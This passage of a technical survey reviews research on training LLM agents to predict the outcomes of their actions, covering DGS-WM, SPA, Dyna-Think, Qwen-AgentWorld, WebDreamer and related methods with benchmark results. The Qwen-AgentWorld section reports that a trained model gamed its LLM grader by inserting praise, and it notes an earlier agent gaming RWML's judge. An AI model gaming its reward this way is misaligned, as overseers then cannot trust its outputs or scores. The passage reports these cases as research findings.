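Here $c_j$ is the unit and $\bar\theta$ denotes the weights that produced the rollout. DGS-WM keeps a unit if its score is more than half a standard deviation above the average for that observation. Suppose an observation has four sentences that score −1.2, −1.1, −1.3 and −0.4. Their mean is −1.0 and their standard deviation is about 0.35, so the cut-off is about −0.82 and DGS-WM keeps only the last sentence.

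In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to find where in New York the director of the film *Big Stone Gap* is based. The search returns 27 sentences, and DGS-WM keeps two, including the text that places the director in Greenwich Village. The agent still reads all 27 before it answers.

The method also reduces the weight of targets that the agent already predicts well. If $\ell$ is the average loss per token on the selected text, the weight is $1 - e^{-\ell}$. A loss of 1.05 gives a weight of 0.65, and 0.105 gives 0.10. PaW treats very unlikely text as noise and nearly ignores it, whereas DGS-WM gives unlikely text the most weight, on the assumption that the selection has already removed the noise.

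Ran and colleagues compared DGS-WM with GRPO and ECHO. Each cell gives their scores in that order. For questions, the score is the percentage of answers that match exactly.

| Task | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single-search questions | 44.6 / 44.3 / 45.8 | 45.9 / 48.8 / 50.1 |
| Multi-search questions | 18.9 / 17.7 / 22.1 | 35.8 / 38.2 / 40.5 |
| WebShop | 37.8 / 40.4 / 43.2 | 43.8 / 45.0 / 47.2 |

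DGS-WM scored highest in every row. On questions, it also beat both alternatives with three other models and three other reinforcement learning algorithms. It led ECHO by a modest 1.4 to 4.4 points. On WebShop's 500 test tasks, that lead amounts to 14 more purchases for the smaller model and 11 for the larger one.

The DGS-WM paper does not include a comparison with PaW. Both methods were tested on WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B, where PaW raised the score from 45.4% with GRPO alone to 54.2%, and DGS-WM raised it from 37.8% to 43.2%. PaW's gain is larger, but the GRPO baselines differ, which shows that the set-ups were not equivalent, so these results don't settle which method is better.

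Selecting targets and weighting them by confidence both contribute to DGS-WM's results. With the 1.7B model, predicting full observations but keeping the confidence weights lowered the multi-search score from 22.1% to 20.3%. Keeping the selection but weighting every target equally lowered it to 21.7%. Selection requires extra computation that ECHO and PaW avoid, because the model must score every unit separately, and a single shopping page can contain more than 60 units.

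The selection also depends on the agent's own response, so after a failed attempt DGS-WM may keep the sentence that misled the agent. Ran and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures correlation and does not show that a unit caused the response. In another of their examples, the answer is "Lieder", and one of the two selected sentences uses the word only in a passing remark about Schubert's songs.

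Search questions raise a further difficulty, because training an agent to predict that a film director lives in Greenwich Village teaches it a fact about one person but little about how search works. DGS-WM still improved scores on all five question collections that its agents had not trained on, so they learned more than the answers to their training questions. But DGS-WM selects the facts that Prime Intellect found risky to train on repeatedly.

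## Can an agent be taught to predict outcomes in its reasoning before it acts?

Prediction can help an agent in two ways. Training may change its weights so that it acts better without ever writing a forecast, which is how most of the methods so far work. Alternatively, the agent may write a forecast $f_t$ in its reasoning and then choose an action after reading it:

$$\pi_\theta(f_t, a_t \mid h_t) = \pi_\theta(f_t \mid h_t)\;\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, f_t).$$

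A forecast made before acting can help the agent choose better or mislead it. RWML has the model reason before it predicts, but separately from choosing actions.

### SPA: replacing the agent's guesses with true states

In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied puzzles whose boards look unfamiliar to a small language model. In Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto targets, and in FrozenLake the player crosses slippery ice without falling into a hole. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the agents less versatile. After training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model solved 25.6% of Sokoban puzzles in a single attempt, up from 16.3%, but the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeded fell from 47.3% to 34.0%.

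The SPA (Self-exPerience Agent) method has the untrained model play the game and, on each turn, write the current state, a plan, the state it expects and its moves. In a sample answer from the Sokoban prompt, the player stands above a box and plans to push it down, step left and move down again. The predicted board shows the player beside the box, ready to push it onto the target.

The model often describes the board incorrectly, so a program replaces both of its state descriptions with correct ones and leaves the plan and moves unchanged. The researchers fine-tune the model on 1,280 of these corrected examples, then train it with PPO on the task reward. They also add the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets to the grid of symbols, which makes it easier to read. Each cell below gives the success rate for a single attempt, followed by the rate of at least one success in eight attempts.

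| Puzzle (1.5B model) | No training | PPO | PPO with coordinates | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 16.3 / 47.3 | 25.6 / 34.0 | 52.7 / 53.9 | 59.8 / 69.5 |
| FrozenLake | 17.2 / 49.2 | 22.1 / 30.7 | 27.6 / 34.8 | 70.9 / 75.0 |
| 4×4 Sudoku | 1.6 / 11.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 39.1 / 72.3 | 59.6 / 94.9 |

The coordinates alone account for 27 of the 34 points gained in the paper's main example, the rise from 25.6% to 59.8% on Sokoban. Prediction training adds much more on FrozenLake, 43 points beyond what the coordinates achieve. Each result comes from a single training run.

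Fine-tuning needs to use the true states. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own guesses instead, its final Sokoban score was 39.2%, lower than when they skipped fine-tuning and used only the coordinates. The benefit of fine-tuning also appears only after reinforcement learning. Right after fine-tuning, the model solved 8.3% of Sokoban puzzles, about half its original rate.

A puzzle program can always report its true state, but a website or a company's database usually can't. The method still improved results outside puzzles, from 30.4% to 52.1% on ALFWorld, though the only model tested there had 0.5 billion parameters. The agent also learned skills specific to its game. After training on Sokoban, it solved 15.9% of FrozenLake puzzles, slightly fewer than the untrained model.

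### Dyna-Think: keeping the forecasts in long reasoning

Large reasoning models already predict outcomes in their reasoning, along with much else. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Dyna-Think*, an earlier paper by the lead author of RWML, tried to keep the predictions and discard the rest. They recorded DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 685 billion parameters, as it operated desktop software. They used GPT-4o to cut R1's reasoning down to checks on the previous step, the simulation relevant to the chosen action, and the action itself, and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to imitate the shortened version.

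The new agent then attempted tasks, and the researchers used 116 of its attempts for prediction training. They compared three training targets: the next screen as text, a description of what changed, and a critique of the agent's prediction. To write the critique, GPT-4o compared the prediction with what happened. In one example, the agent expects a weather forecast to load after it types "New York" into a search box, and the critique warns that it may need another action to select the city. GPT-4o inserts the critique right after the prediction, so the agent learns to write such doubts before it can see the outcome.

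After prediction training, every version learned from the same 35 successful attempts. The table gives results on 174 tasks based on OSWorld, a benchmark that uses real desktop applications.

| Agent | Average success | Success in at least one of three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened reasoning only | 22.6 | 35.6 |
| With successful attempts, no prediction | 23.2 | 38.5 |
| With next-screen prediction | 25.9 | 43.1 |
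| With prediction of changes | 23.2 | 38.5 |
| With critiques | 26.6 | 44.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.2 | 44.8 |

With critiques, the small agent nearly matched R1 when it had three attempts, but R1 was still more reliable. Critiques and next-screen prediction did about equally well, since their averages differ by less than the variation between runs. On WindowsAgentArena, which uses an operating system the agent had not trained on, next-screen prediction scored higher, at 34.9% against 32.8%. These results are some evidence against the idea that forecasts must appear in the reasoning to be useful, because next-screen prediction was a separate training exercise and only the critiques trained the agent to write something new before acting.

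### Forecasting the rest of the task

*Internalizing the Future* has the agent forecast how the whole task will go. At each turn, it writes an imagined sequence of events, a few keywords, an analysis of the plan and its confidence, as a percentage, that the plan will succeed. Then it reasons about the next step and acts.

The question in one training example is when the clown who founded the Litsedei theatre company with Vladimir Olshansky was born. The imagined sequence has two searches, one for the co-founder's name and one for his birth year, with a confidence of 95%. The first search returns the name Slava Polunin and the second gives the year 1950. This forecast is close to an ordinary plan because it specifies what kind of information each search should return but not what the pages will contain.

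A teacher model, DeepSeek V3.1, writes these passages after seeing what happens later in the recording. Its instructions forbid "spoilers", so it should write that the agent expects to find a candidate's name without giving the name. Otherwise the agent would learn to state facts it could not yet know. The teacher doesn't always follow this rule. In one of the paper's samples, the question describes a reggae musician without naming him, and the teacher's first passage already names Alpha Blondy.

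The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model in three stages.

1. **Mid-training.** This large-scale stage comes between general pretraining and fine-tuning. The model reads about 200 billion tokens of agent trajectories, with forecasts inserted at random turns. The forecasts add only about 3 billion tokens.
2. **Fine-tuning.** About 4,000 search trajectories and 2,000 mathematics trajectories teach the model to write its forecasts in a fixed format.
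3. **Reinforcement learning.** The agent earns rewards for its forecasts as well as its answers.

The first stage is needed because fine-tuning alone taught the model the format of a forecast but not how to predict outcomes. The researchers call this the format-capability gap. After ordinary mid-training and then fine-tuning on forecasts, the agent followed the format 99.86% of the time but answered 37.4% of search questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for an agent that wrote no forecasts. When asked who threw the overalls in Mistress Murphy's chowder, it predicted with 100% confidence that a search would give a direct answer. Then, before searching, it wrote that it wasn't "getting the right results".

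### A reward for honest confidence

In the third stage, a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 earns the reward

$$R_{\text{calib}} = I - (q - I)^2,$$

where $I$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for poor probability forecasts. An agent that was 90% confident gets 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. If it had stated 5% before the wrong answer, it would have lost almost nothing.

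If the plan succeeds with probability $p$ and the agent states probability $q$, the expected penalty is $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$. Its derivative with respect to $q$ is $2(q-p)$, so the agent minimizes the expected penalty by stating the true probability, $q = p$.

The agent's confidence also helps to train its actions. Each action's advantage is the usual GRPO advantage for the whole attempt plus $\omega$ times an advantage based on the confidence at that step. This gives separate feedback on each step of a long task. It could also reward an agent for overstating its confidence in its plan, so the calibration reward is needed to keep the confidence accurate. Average search accuracy was 49.1% with ordinary GRPO, 50.6% with $\omega = 0.2$ and 49.2% with $\omega = 0.5$.

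The agent also earns a reward for keywords that turn up later in the attempt. It can easily earn this reward with general words, such as its keywords for the second Litsedei search ("agent, target, biographical, fact, search"). Removing the reward lowered search accuracy by only half a point.

The evidence that the agent's confidence is well calibrated consists of examples. In one, the agent answers correctly with 95% confidence. In another, its confidence falls from 90% to 25% as it struggles with a counting problem, and it answers incorrectly. To establish calibration, the researchers would need to group all the agent's forecasts by confidence and check, for instance, whether plans rated at 90% succeed 90% of the time.

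*ANTE* (2026) ties a coding agent's confidence to the result of a single step, which the agent can check sooner. The agent forecasts the result and states whether it trusts the forecast. It earns a reward when a forecast it trusts comes true, even if the forecast was that a test would fail, so it has no reason to forecast too optimistically.

### Does writing the forecast help?

The ablations in *Internalizing the Future* come close to comparing the two ways prediction might help. The columns below give average accuracy, for search on seven sets of questions and for mathematics over 30 attempts at problems from the AIME, an American school competition. All the agents went through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning.

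| Mid-training | Forecast written before acting | Search | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 46.1 | 28.0 |
| Ordinary | Forecast and confidence | 47.0 | 28.0 |
| Ordinary, then implicit world modelling | None | 48.4 | 28.6 |
| With forecasts | None | 45.2 | 27.8 |
| With forecasts | Forecast only | 48.7 | 27.7 |
| With forecasts | Forecast and confidence | 49.1 | 28.4 |
| With forecasts | Forecast and confidence, with the extra rewards | 50.6 | 29.5 |

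In this experiment, mid-training on forecasts did not help agents that then acted without writing forecasts. Agents with the same mid-training that wrote a forecast and their confidence in it scored 3.9 points higher on search.

Implicit world modelling, the method of Zhang and colleagues, whose agents act without a forecast, reached 48.4% on search with no special mid-training. The full three-stage method scored 2.2 points higher on search and 0.9 higher on mathematics, but it required inserting forecasts throughout a very large dataset. The comparison would have been fairer if the researchers had also combined implicit world modelling with the new mid-training.

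### Qwen-AgentWorld: prediction on a large scale

The Qwen team at Alibaba trained *Qwen-AgentWorld* on more than 10 million interaction trajectories from seven domains: web search, command-line terminals, software engineering, Android phones, websites, desktop computers and tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The trajectories came from machines the team ran to collect them, from public recordings and from the team's earlier work on agents.

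Training again has three stages. In continued pretraining, the model predicts raw observations without reasoning and also reads professional texts in fields such as law and medicine. Many tools just repeat the request they receive, so the loss includes only 5% of the tokens in such replies. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to reason before it predicts, using 7,094 examples that a judge selected from a general reasoning model's attempts.

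In the last stage, reinforcement learning, a language model compares each prediction with the real observation and grades its format, facts, consistency, realism and completeness. Like the agent that gamed RWML's experimental judge, the model being trained exploited the grading, in this case by adding praise to its predictions, such as a line reporting that an operation had "completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". Part of the reward therefore comes from programs that check whether a prediction is correct, which praise can't influence.

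The team tested the simulator on 2,170 observations from runs by leading agents, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. The larger model, with 397 billion parameters, scored 58.71 out of 100, while GPT-5.4 scored 58.25. World-model training raised the larger model's score from 54.74 to 58.71 and a 35-billion-parameter model's score from 47.73 to 56.39. The larger model predicted software tools best (68.49) and search results worst (37.82), since a model can't work out what is on an unseen web page by reasoning.

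Some of the skill transfers across domains. When the team gave a 35B model reinforcement learning only on terminal output, its score rose by 14.2 points on terminal, 11.8 on search, 11.5 on software engineering and 5.0 on MCP tools.

The trained model can serve as a separate simulator for other agents. One agent practised in invented worlds where the simulator made up every search result. It scored 50.3 on WideSearch, a test of collecting facts from the real web, while an agent that practised with a live search engine scored 45.6. The simulator was told to leave full answers out of its search snippets, which taught the agent to open more pages. Without good instructions for the simulator, practice with simulated tools slightly lowered an agent's score on Tool Decathlon, from 32.4 to 31.5.

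### From predicting to acting

To test whether learning to predict makes a model a better agent, the team trained a 35B model using only the reinforcement learning stage, with no earlier world-model training. During training, the model predicted one observation at a time and never called a tool. The team then evaluated it as an agent without further training.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
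| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval (everyday digital work) | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench (everyday digital work) | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| BFCL v4 (function calls) | 62.3 | 71.3 |

The last three benchmarks cover domains absent from the prediction data, yet they show some of the largest gains. In the RWML experiments, training on token-level prediction badly damaged agents when no training on actions followed. Here, as in RWML itself, the model learned from reasoning and predictions it had written itself, and it kept its ability to act.

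The experiment has no control model that was trained on a different task for the same time. The researchers point out that predicting observations exercises reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction following and long-context handling. Reinforcement learning on another task that requires these skills might also have improved the agent.

### The mail server

The researchers also took the turns on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in which the agent explicitly predicted in its reasoning what the terminal would do, and compared each prediction with the real response. The share of predictions that were correct in meaning rose from 69.9% before prediction training to 78.3% after it.

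One task shows how a better forecast might lead to a better action. The agent has to set up a mailing list so that a message to reading-group-join@local.edu reaches Mailman, the program that handles subscriptions. A mail server called Postfix receives the message first. Both versions of the agent, before and after training, add a routing rule that sends list messages to Mailman, but Postfix still rejects the message and reports that the recipient is unknown.

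The untrained version predicts that Postfix will choose a route before checking the recipient, so a routing rule should be enough. It tries one routing setting after another until it runs out of time. The trained version predicts that Postfix will check the recipient first, so a routing rule alone won't be enough. It adds the mailing list's addresses to the table of known recipients. The message then passes the check, the routing rule sends it to Mailman, and the task succeeds.

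### Does the forecast drive the action?

In the mail-server example, each action fits the forecast before it, but the forecast may not have caused the action. The training may have taught the model how Postfix works, and that knowledge could have produced both. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes between actions a model generates through its reasoning and actions it generates alongside that reasoning. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that an agent's stated plan may be a plausible justification that does not determine the outcome.

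The four main papers offer different kinds of evidence, and each has another possible explanation.

| Paper | Evidence | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Sokoban success was 25.6% with a plan alone and 36.3% with a plan and a forecast, both without coordinates | The agent with a plan alone had no fine-tuning stage |
| Yu and colleagues | Agents succeeded more often on tasks where their forecasts were accurate (correlations of 0.32 to 0.45) | Easy tasks are easier both to predict and to complete |
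| *Internalizing the Future* | With the same mid-training, search accuracy was 45.2% without forecasts and 49.1% with them | Writing any plan before acting might help |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | Forecasts and task success improved together | Better knowledge may improve both |

Chen and colleagues partly answer the objection to their result. Fine-tuning no longer helped when they hid the states, so the extra training was not enough by itself. But during reinforcement learning, the share of correct forecasts rose from 31.9% to about 47% and then levelled off, while the agent kept solving more puzzles.

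Yu and colleagues' results show a similar gap. Training on successful attempts raised forecast accuracy from 38.9% to 46.6%, but average success rose by only 0.6 points. In one search example from *Internalizing the Future*, the agent put its confidence at 5% but still gave the answer, which was wrong. After so many failed searches, though, it may have been close to its ten-turn limit.

Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, give a reason why training an agent to forecast could work even if it ignores the forecasts it writes. Their agent designs molecules and predicts each one's properties before an evaluator measures them. They argue that the predictions and designs come from the same internal representation, so rewarding accurate predictions also improves the representation used for design.

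The most direct test is to change the reasoning and see whether the action changes. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) did this with agents deciding whether to move a file, using pairs of histories that differed in whether the file was locked. The agents never moved a locked file when they wrote their own reasoning. They often did when they were given reasoning written for the unlocked version. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, compared with 45 when the file really was unlocked. Qwen3.5-9B moved it in 41 of 104 pairs, the same number as when the file was unlocked.

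These agents acted on the written reasoning even when it conflicted with facts in their own history, so written reasoning can determine what an agent does. But the swapped text described the current state of a file, and the agents had not been specially trained to predict outcomes. The same test would work on the mail server, by giving the trained agent the untrained agent's forecast. If the trained agent then went back to changing routing rules, the forecast would be determining its choice.

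### The cost in tokens

Agents write more text when they state forecasts. In *Internalizing the Future*, forecasts lengthened the average search attempt by 18.5%, from 2,604 tokens to 3,085. They lengthened mathematics attempts by only 3.2%, because those agents already wrote a lot of reasoning.

The difference is much larger in comparison with an agent that writes no reasoning. Yu and colleagues trained three agents on the same successful R1 attempts and measured their output relative to GPT-4o's. The ranges below run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

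| What the agent learned to write | Tokens, relative to GPT-4o | Average success on OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.1 to 0.5 | 17.1 |
| Shortened reasoning with forecasts | 1.1 to 2.5 | 22.6 |
| R1's full reasoning | 1.6 to 6.0 | 20.9 |

The shortened reasoning used about half as many tokens as R1's full reasoning and worked at least as well. Compared with no reasoning, it used at least five times as many tokens and scored 5.5 points higher. The agent used some of those tokens to check earlier steps, so the forecasts account for only part of the extra tokens and part of the gain.

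In SPA, the agents settled at 160 to 175 tokens per response after two or more passes over the fine-tuning data. Success kept improving with further passes while length stayed about the same, so longer responses do not explain the later gains.

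## Can an agent choose better by comparing the predicted outcomes of several actions?

An agent that forecasts the result of one action can only go ahead with that action or reconsider it. The main alternative to implicit world modelling is to compare several actions. The policy proposes actions $a^1, \dots, a^K$, a world model writes the predicted outcome $\hat{o}^i$ of each, and an evaluator $V$ scores the outcomes. The agent then executes the action with the best score:

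$$a_t = \arg\max_{a^i}\; V(h_t, a^i, \hat{o}^i).$$

Comparing predicted outcomes requires no further training of the policy, so it works even with a commercial model whose weights are secret. The agent can also predict the outcome of an irreversible action, such as placing an order, without taking it. But it must run a world model and an evaluator at every step.

### Scoring three candidates

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the procedure with a web agent, WebDreamer. In the paper's example, the agent is looking for a disk in an online shop and considers three actions. GPT-4o predicts each action's outcome, then grades that outcome as complete (1.0), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The agent averages several grades for each action. Clicking "Electronics" scores highest, at 0.8. The table shows how such a score could arise.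 Its outcomes, grades and scores for the other two actions are invented.

| Candidate action | Predicted outcome | Grades | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click "Office Products" | Paper, desks and printers | 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Click "Electronics" | A list of categories that includes data storage | 1, 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Type "Disk" in the search box | Disks mixed with unrelated products | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4 |

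The agent clicks "Electronics", reads the real page and repeats the process from there. Errors in the prediction matter only if they change which action scores highest, so the prediction could be wrong about every category except data storage and still lead to the right click.

### The first trained predictors for web agents

In October 2024, Chae and colleagues tested whether leading models could predict the results of their actions on 100 WebArena tasks. They showed each model a page, an action and two possible next pages, one real and one similar but wrong. Four models picked the real page 54.75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The models did much better at using outcomes than at predicting them. Given ten possible actions, GPT-4o picked the correct one 53% of the time from the current page alone, and 73% of the time when it also saw the page each action would produce.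 Those next pages were real, so the same improvement would require perfect predictions.

They then trained a world model to describe what an action changes, using about 14,000 transitions that GPT-4o-mini had collected while attempting 870 synthetic tasks. They trained a second 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the evaluator, using demonstrations from Mind2Web, a collection of more than 2,000 tasks on 137 websites. The evaluator learned to predict how much of the demonstration was complete, so the third step of ten was labelled 0.3. This label is easy to compute, but it treats every step as equal progress.

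The table gives success rates on WebArena's 812 tasks. The tree search agent, from earlier work, tries actions in the real environment instead of predicting their results.

| Agent | Without comparing actions | Comparing actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with predicted outcomes | 12.8 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o with tree search | 15.0 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini with predicted outcomes | 9.4 | 13.5 |

With GPT-4o-mini, success rose from 11.6% to 22.3% on map tasks but only from 18.8% to 19.3% on shopping tasks. Chae and colleagues suggest that a shop is harder to learn because its product lists vary so much.

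On Mind2Web, an agent that used GPT-3.5 Turbo and stored workflows completed 15.3% of new tasks on familiar websites. Adding the world model raised this to 25.4%. The gains were much smaller on unfamiliar websites (6.2% to 8.5%) and in unfamiliar domains (9.5% to 10.1%).

The agent that predicted outcomes took 140 seconds per task on average, compared with 748 for tree search, which tries the actions and has to repeat earlier ones whenever it backs out of a path. Tree search's calls to the commercial models also cost 6.8 times as much, partly because its agent processed images as well as text.

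The predictor needed training to be useful. On the sample of 200 tasks where the trained model raised success from 18.0% to 22.0%, the agent completed 17.5% when an untrained GPT-4o-mini made the predictions. These differences are small, since the trained model's lead is eight tasks over the 18.0% baseline and nine over GPT-4o-mini. Comparing several actions also worked better than reconsidering one. The agent completed 22.3% of map tasks when it compared several actions, and 13.4% when it read the predicted result of one action and could then choose again.

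Gu and colleagues had more success with an untrained predictor, but they used GPT-4o, a larger model. Their agent, WebDreamer, completed 23.6% of tasks on VisualWebArena, a version of WebArena that relies on images. An agent that acted without predictions completed 17.6%, and one that used tree search completed 26.2%. On 100 tasks from live websites, where tree search is impractical because the agent cannot undo its actions, predictions raised success from 26% to 37%. Using an untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the predictor did not help on VisualWebArena (17.2%), but training it on 3.1 million web interactions raised success to 21.9%. The agent gained little when GPT-4o scored the actions without predicting their outcomes.

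### Looking several steps ahead

A one-step prediction can miss a consequence that appears later, but longer predictions accumulate errors. WebDreamer did best when it predicted one step ahead and did worse with two or three. Its imagined next actions often used buttons or links that the predicted page did not contain. Since these actions always seemed to help with the task, every path looked plausible and the scores no longer separated good actions from bad ones.

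In *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent decides at each step how far to look ahead, up to $K_{\max}$ steps. It imagines a single path of that length by alternating between its own policy and a separate world model, then reads the path and chooses an action. If it chooses zero steps, it acts without looking ahead, as an ordinary agent would.

One version needs no policy training. Another learns suitable lengths from expert recordings. For each recorded step, the researchers choose the length $k$ that makes the expert's action $a^*$ most likely after a charge for every imagined step:

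$$\tilde{K} = \arg\max_k \big[\log p(a^* \mid s, \hat{\tau}^{(k)}) - 0.2\,k\big],$$

where $s$ is the current situation and $\hat{\tau}^{(k)}$ is the imagined path. Suppose the expert's action has a probability of 0.30 with no lookahead and 0.50, 0.65 and 0.70 with one, two and three steps. The scores are then −1.20, −0.89, −0.83 and −0.96, so the label is two steps. There is a possible flaw in these labels. The researchers build the path from the expert's own actions, so the correct action may become more likely just because the path contains it. The agent afterwards trains on the task reward, again with a charge for lookahead.

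In ALFWorld, the imagined states became less accurate with every step, and the success rate was highest at three steps. The table compares the trained version of Imagine-then-Plan with implicit world modelling (IWM), which the researchers reproduced on the same models. Each cell gives the success rate for IWM first, then for Imagine-then-Plan.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld (unseen tasks) | WebShop |
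|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8 / 85.1 | 57.6 / 58.9 | 56.2 / 60.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.1 / 88.6 | 54.3 / 57.0 | 57.3 / 68.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.9 / 87.1 | 56.3 / 57.6 | 58.6 / 67.5 |

Imagine-then-Plan scored higher than the IWM baseline in every comparison, but it included a stage of reinforcement learning, whereas the baseline used only IWM, a form of imitation learning. Without that stage, the Qwen3-8B agent with lookahead completed 71.4% of ALFWorld tasks, well below IWM's 82.1% and barely above the 70.7% for plain imitation learning. Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also greatly improves IWM agents, so a fair comparison would use it for both methods.

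Liu and colleagues also tested whether the version without policy training benefited from its predictions or just from extra computation. With Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, an agent that reasoned before each action completed 19.3% of tasks. Another agent, which used a similar amount of computation to propose several actions and choose one without predicting outcomes, completed 36.4%. Imagine-then-Plan completed 41.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came without a world model, and the predictions added about seven successes in 140 tasks.

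### The value of better predictions

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* isolates the effect of the predictions more cleanly in a diagnostic test. A partly trained 4-billion-parameter agent sampled four actions at every step in 274 ALFWorld games, and the test varied only how the agent chose among them.

| How the agent picks an action | Success |
|---|---|
| Takes the first sample | 54.4 |
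| Takes the most common of the four | 56.9 |
| Takes the best outcome predicted by an untrained model | 61.7 |
| Takes the best outcome predicted by a trained model | 66.4 |
| Takes the best true outcome | 70.4 |

The researchers got the true outcomes by trying each action in a copy of the game. The evaluator was the critic from the agent's PPO training, which estimates the current policy's chance of completing the task. The last three rows use the same policy and critic, so the differences between them come from the quality of the outcomes. Using the trained predictor scored 9.5 points higher than a majority vote, while using true outcomes scored 13.5 points higher.

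The critic did more than recognize actions that would complete the task immediately. An agent that took such an action whenever there was one, and otherwise used a majority vote, reached only 59.5%.

The remaining gap in success between using predicted and true outcomes comes largely from the list of available actions, which the world model did not predict. ALFWorld provides a new list after each action, but the predicted outcomes kept the old one. With true observations and the old list, success was 65.3%, about the same as with the trained predictor. The predictor's guesses about hidden objects were usually inexact, but they also seem to have helped. Success fell to 59.1% when the researchers deleted newly revealed objects from the true observations.

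### Judging outcomes is the weak link

Even with perfect predictions, an agent still has to judge which outcome is better. The researchers tested the critic's ability to do this on 195 pairs of actions, each from the same situation. They estimated each action's real chance of success by letting the agent continue from it three times, and kept only pairs whose estimates differed. The critic ordered 57% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 53% on the half of the pairs where the values it gave the two actions were closest, and 71% on the quarter where they were furthest apart. It correctly ordered 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action led to success all three times and the other never did.

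A critic this weak can still help because most choices have little effect on success. Suppose nine decisions each change the chance of success by 1 percentage point and a tenth decision changes it by 30. A critic that chooses at random on the first nine but correctly on the tenth captures most of the available benefit. The median gap between the critic's two values was 0.008, so most of its preferences were close to ties.

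General-purpose models can also misuse good predictions. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine vision-language models from 2024 and 2025 try out actions in an exact copy of their environment, such as a virtual home or a simple puzzle. Most models performed worse on average with access to this simulator, and only OpenAI's GPT-5 models were an exception. Some models rarely used the simulator, and others misread or ignored its results. Requiring models to simulate did not reliably help. With a fixed procedure of proposing, predicting and scoring, the agent does not have to decide when to simulate, but the scores are no more reliable.

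Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, analyse these sources of error separately. A language model gives each predicted outcome a penalty $C^{(k)}$ from 0 to 100, based on its progress and risk, and each action gets a weight proportional to $e^{-C^{(k)}/10}$. Two actions with penalties of 20 and 40 would get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. In the final step, the agent takes these weights into account when choosing an action.

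The researchers prove a limit on how much worse the chosen action can be than the best possible one. The limit depends on whether the candidates included a good action, how inaccurate the costs were, and whether the final step followed the weights sensibly. Costs can be wrong because of a bad prediction or a bad judgement of a correct one. The limit is loose, because with eight candidates the weighting rule alone adds up to 21 points on the 100-point scale, but it explains why adding candidates may not help.

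Comparing several actions helped only slightly for an agent built on Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model. The agent completed 60.4% of ALFWorld tasks when it considered one candidate action per step, 65.7% with eight and 64.2% with sixteen. An agent that only reasoned before acting completed 20.1%, so comparing actions accounted for little of the total gain. The method also keeps a memory of earlier attempts, but the agent still completed 56.7% of tasks without this memory. Most of the gain must therefore come from the rest of the procedure, which makes the agent consider each action much more carefully.

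### Moving the comparisons into training

If comparing outcomes reveals better actions, a policy could learn to prefer those actions and make the comparisons unnecessary. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* first tests this with a single training update. The agent played 500 new games, and the world model and critic labelled the best candidate action at each of 8,042 decisions. One pass over these labels, with no task reward, raised the success rate of the policy acting alone from 57.1% to 65.3%, almost as high as when it compared outcomes at every step. Training on majority-vote labels from the same data instead left the success rate at 56.9%.

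WM-PPO repeats this throughout PPO training. At each step of a main attempt, the policy samples four actions and executes the first, as it would in ordinary PPO. The world model, a separate set of adapter weights, predicts the next observation for each different action. The critic $V_\psi$ then values the predicted next situation:

$$\hat{q}(a) = V_\psi\big(\hat{s}_{t+1}(a)\big).$$

In ScienceWorld, an observation can show that the task has ended. If the world model predicts such an observation, the value is 1 for completion or 0 for failure.

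Suppose the agent is holding a dirty plate that it must clean and put in a cabinet. These are invented values for four sampled actions.

| Sampled action | Value of predicted outcome | Auxiliary advantage before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the sink (executed) | 0.60 | +0.75 |
| Go to the cabinet | 0.40 | −0.25 |
| Go to the cabinet | 0.40 | −0.25 |
| Examine the plate | 0.44 | −0.25 |

**Training the policy.** Let $z_k$ be 1 if sample $k$ is the preferred action and 0 otherwise, and let $\bar{z}$ be the average over the four samples. Each sample gets an auxiliary advantage

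$$A^{\text{aux}}_k = w\,(z_k - \bar{z}),$$

where $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Here $\bar{z}$ is 0.25, which gives the last column of the table. PPO trains on these advantages alongside the usual ones from real attempts. The policy learns to prefer the sink even though the agent never went to the cabinet.

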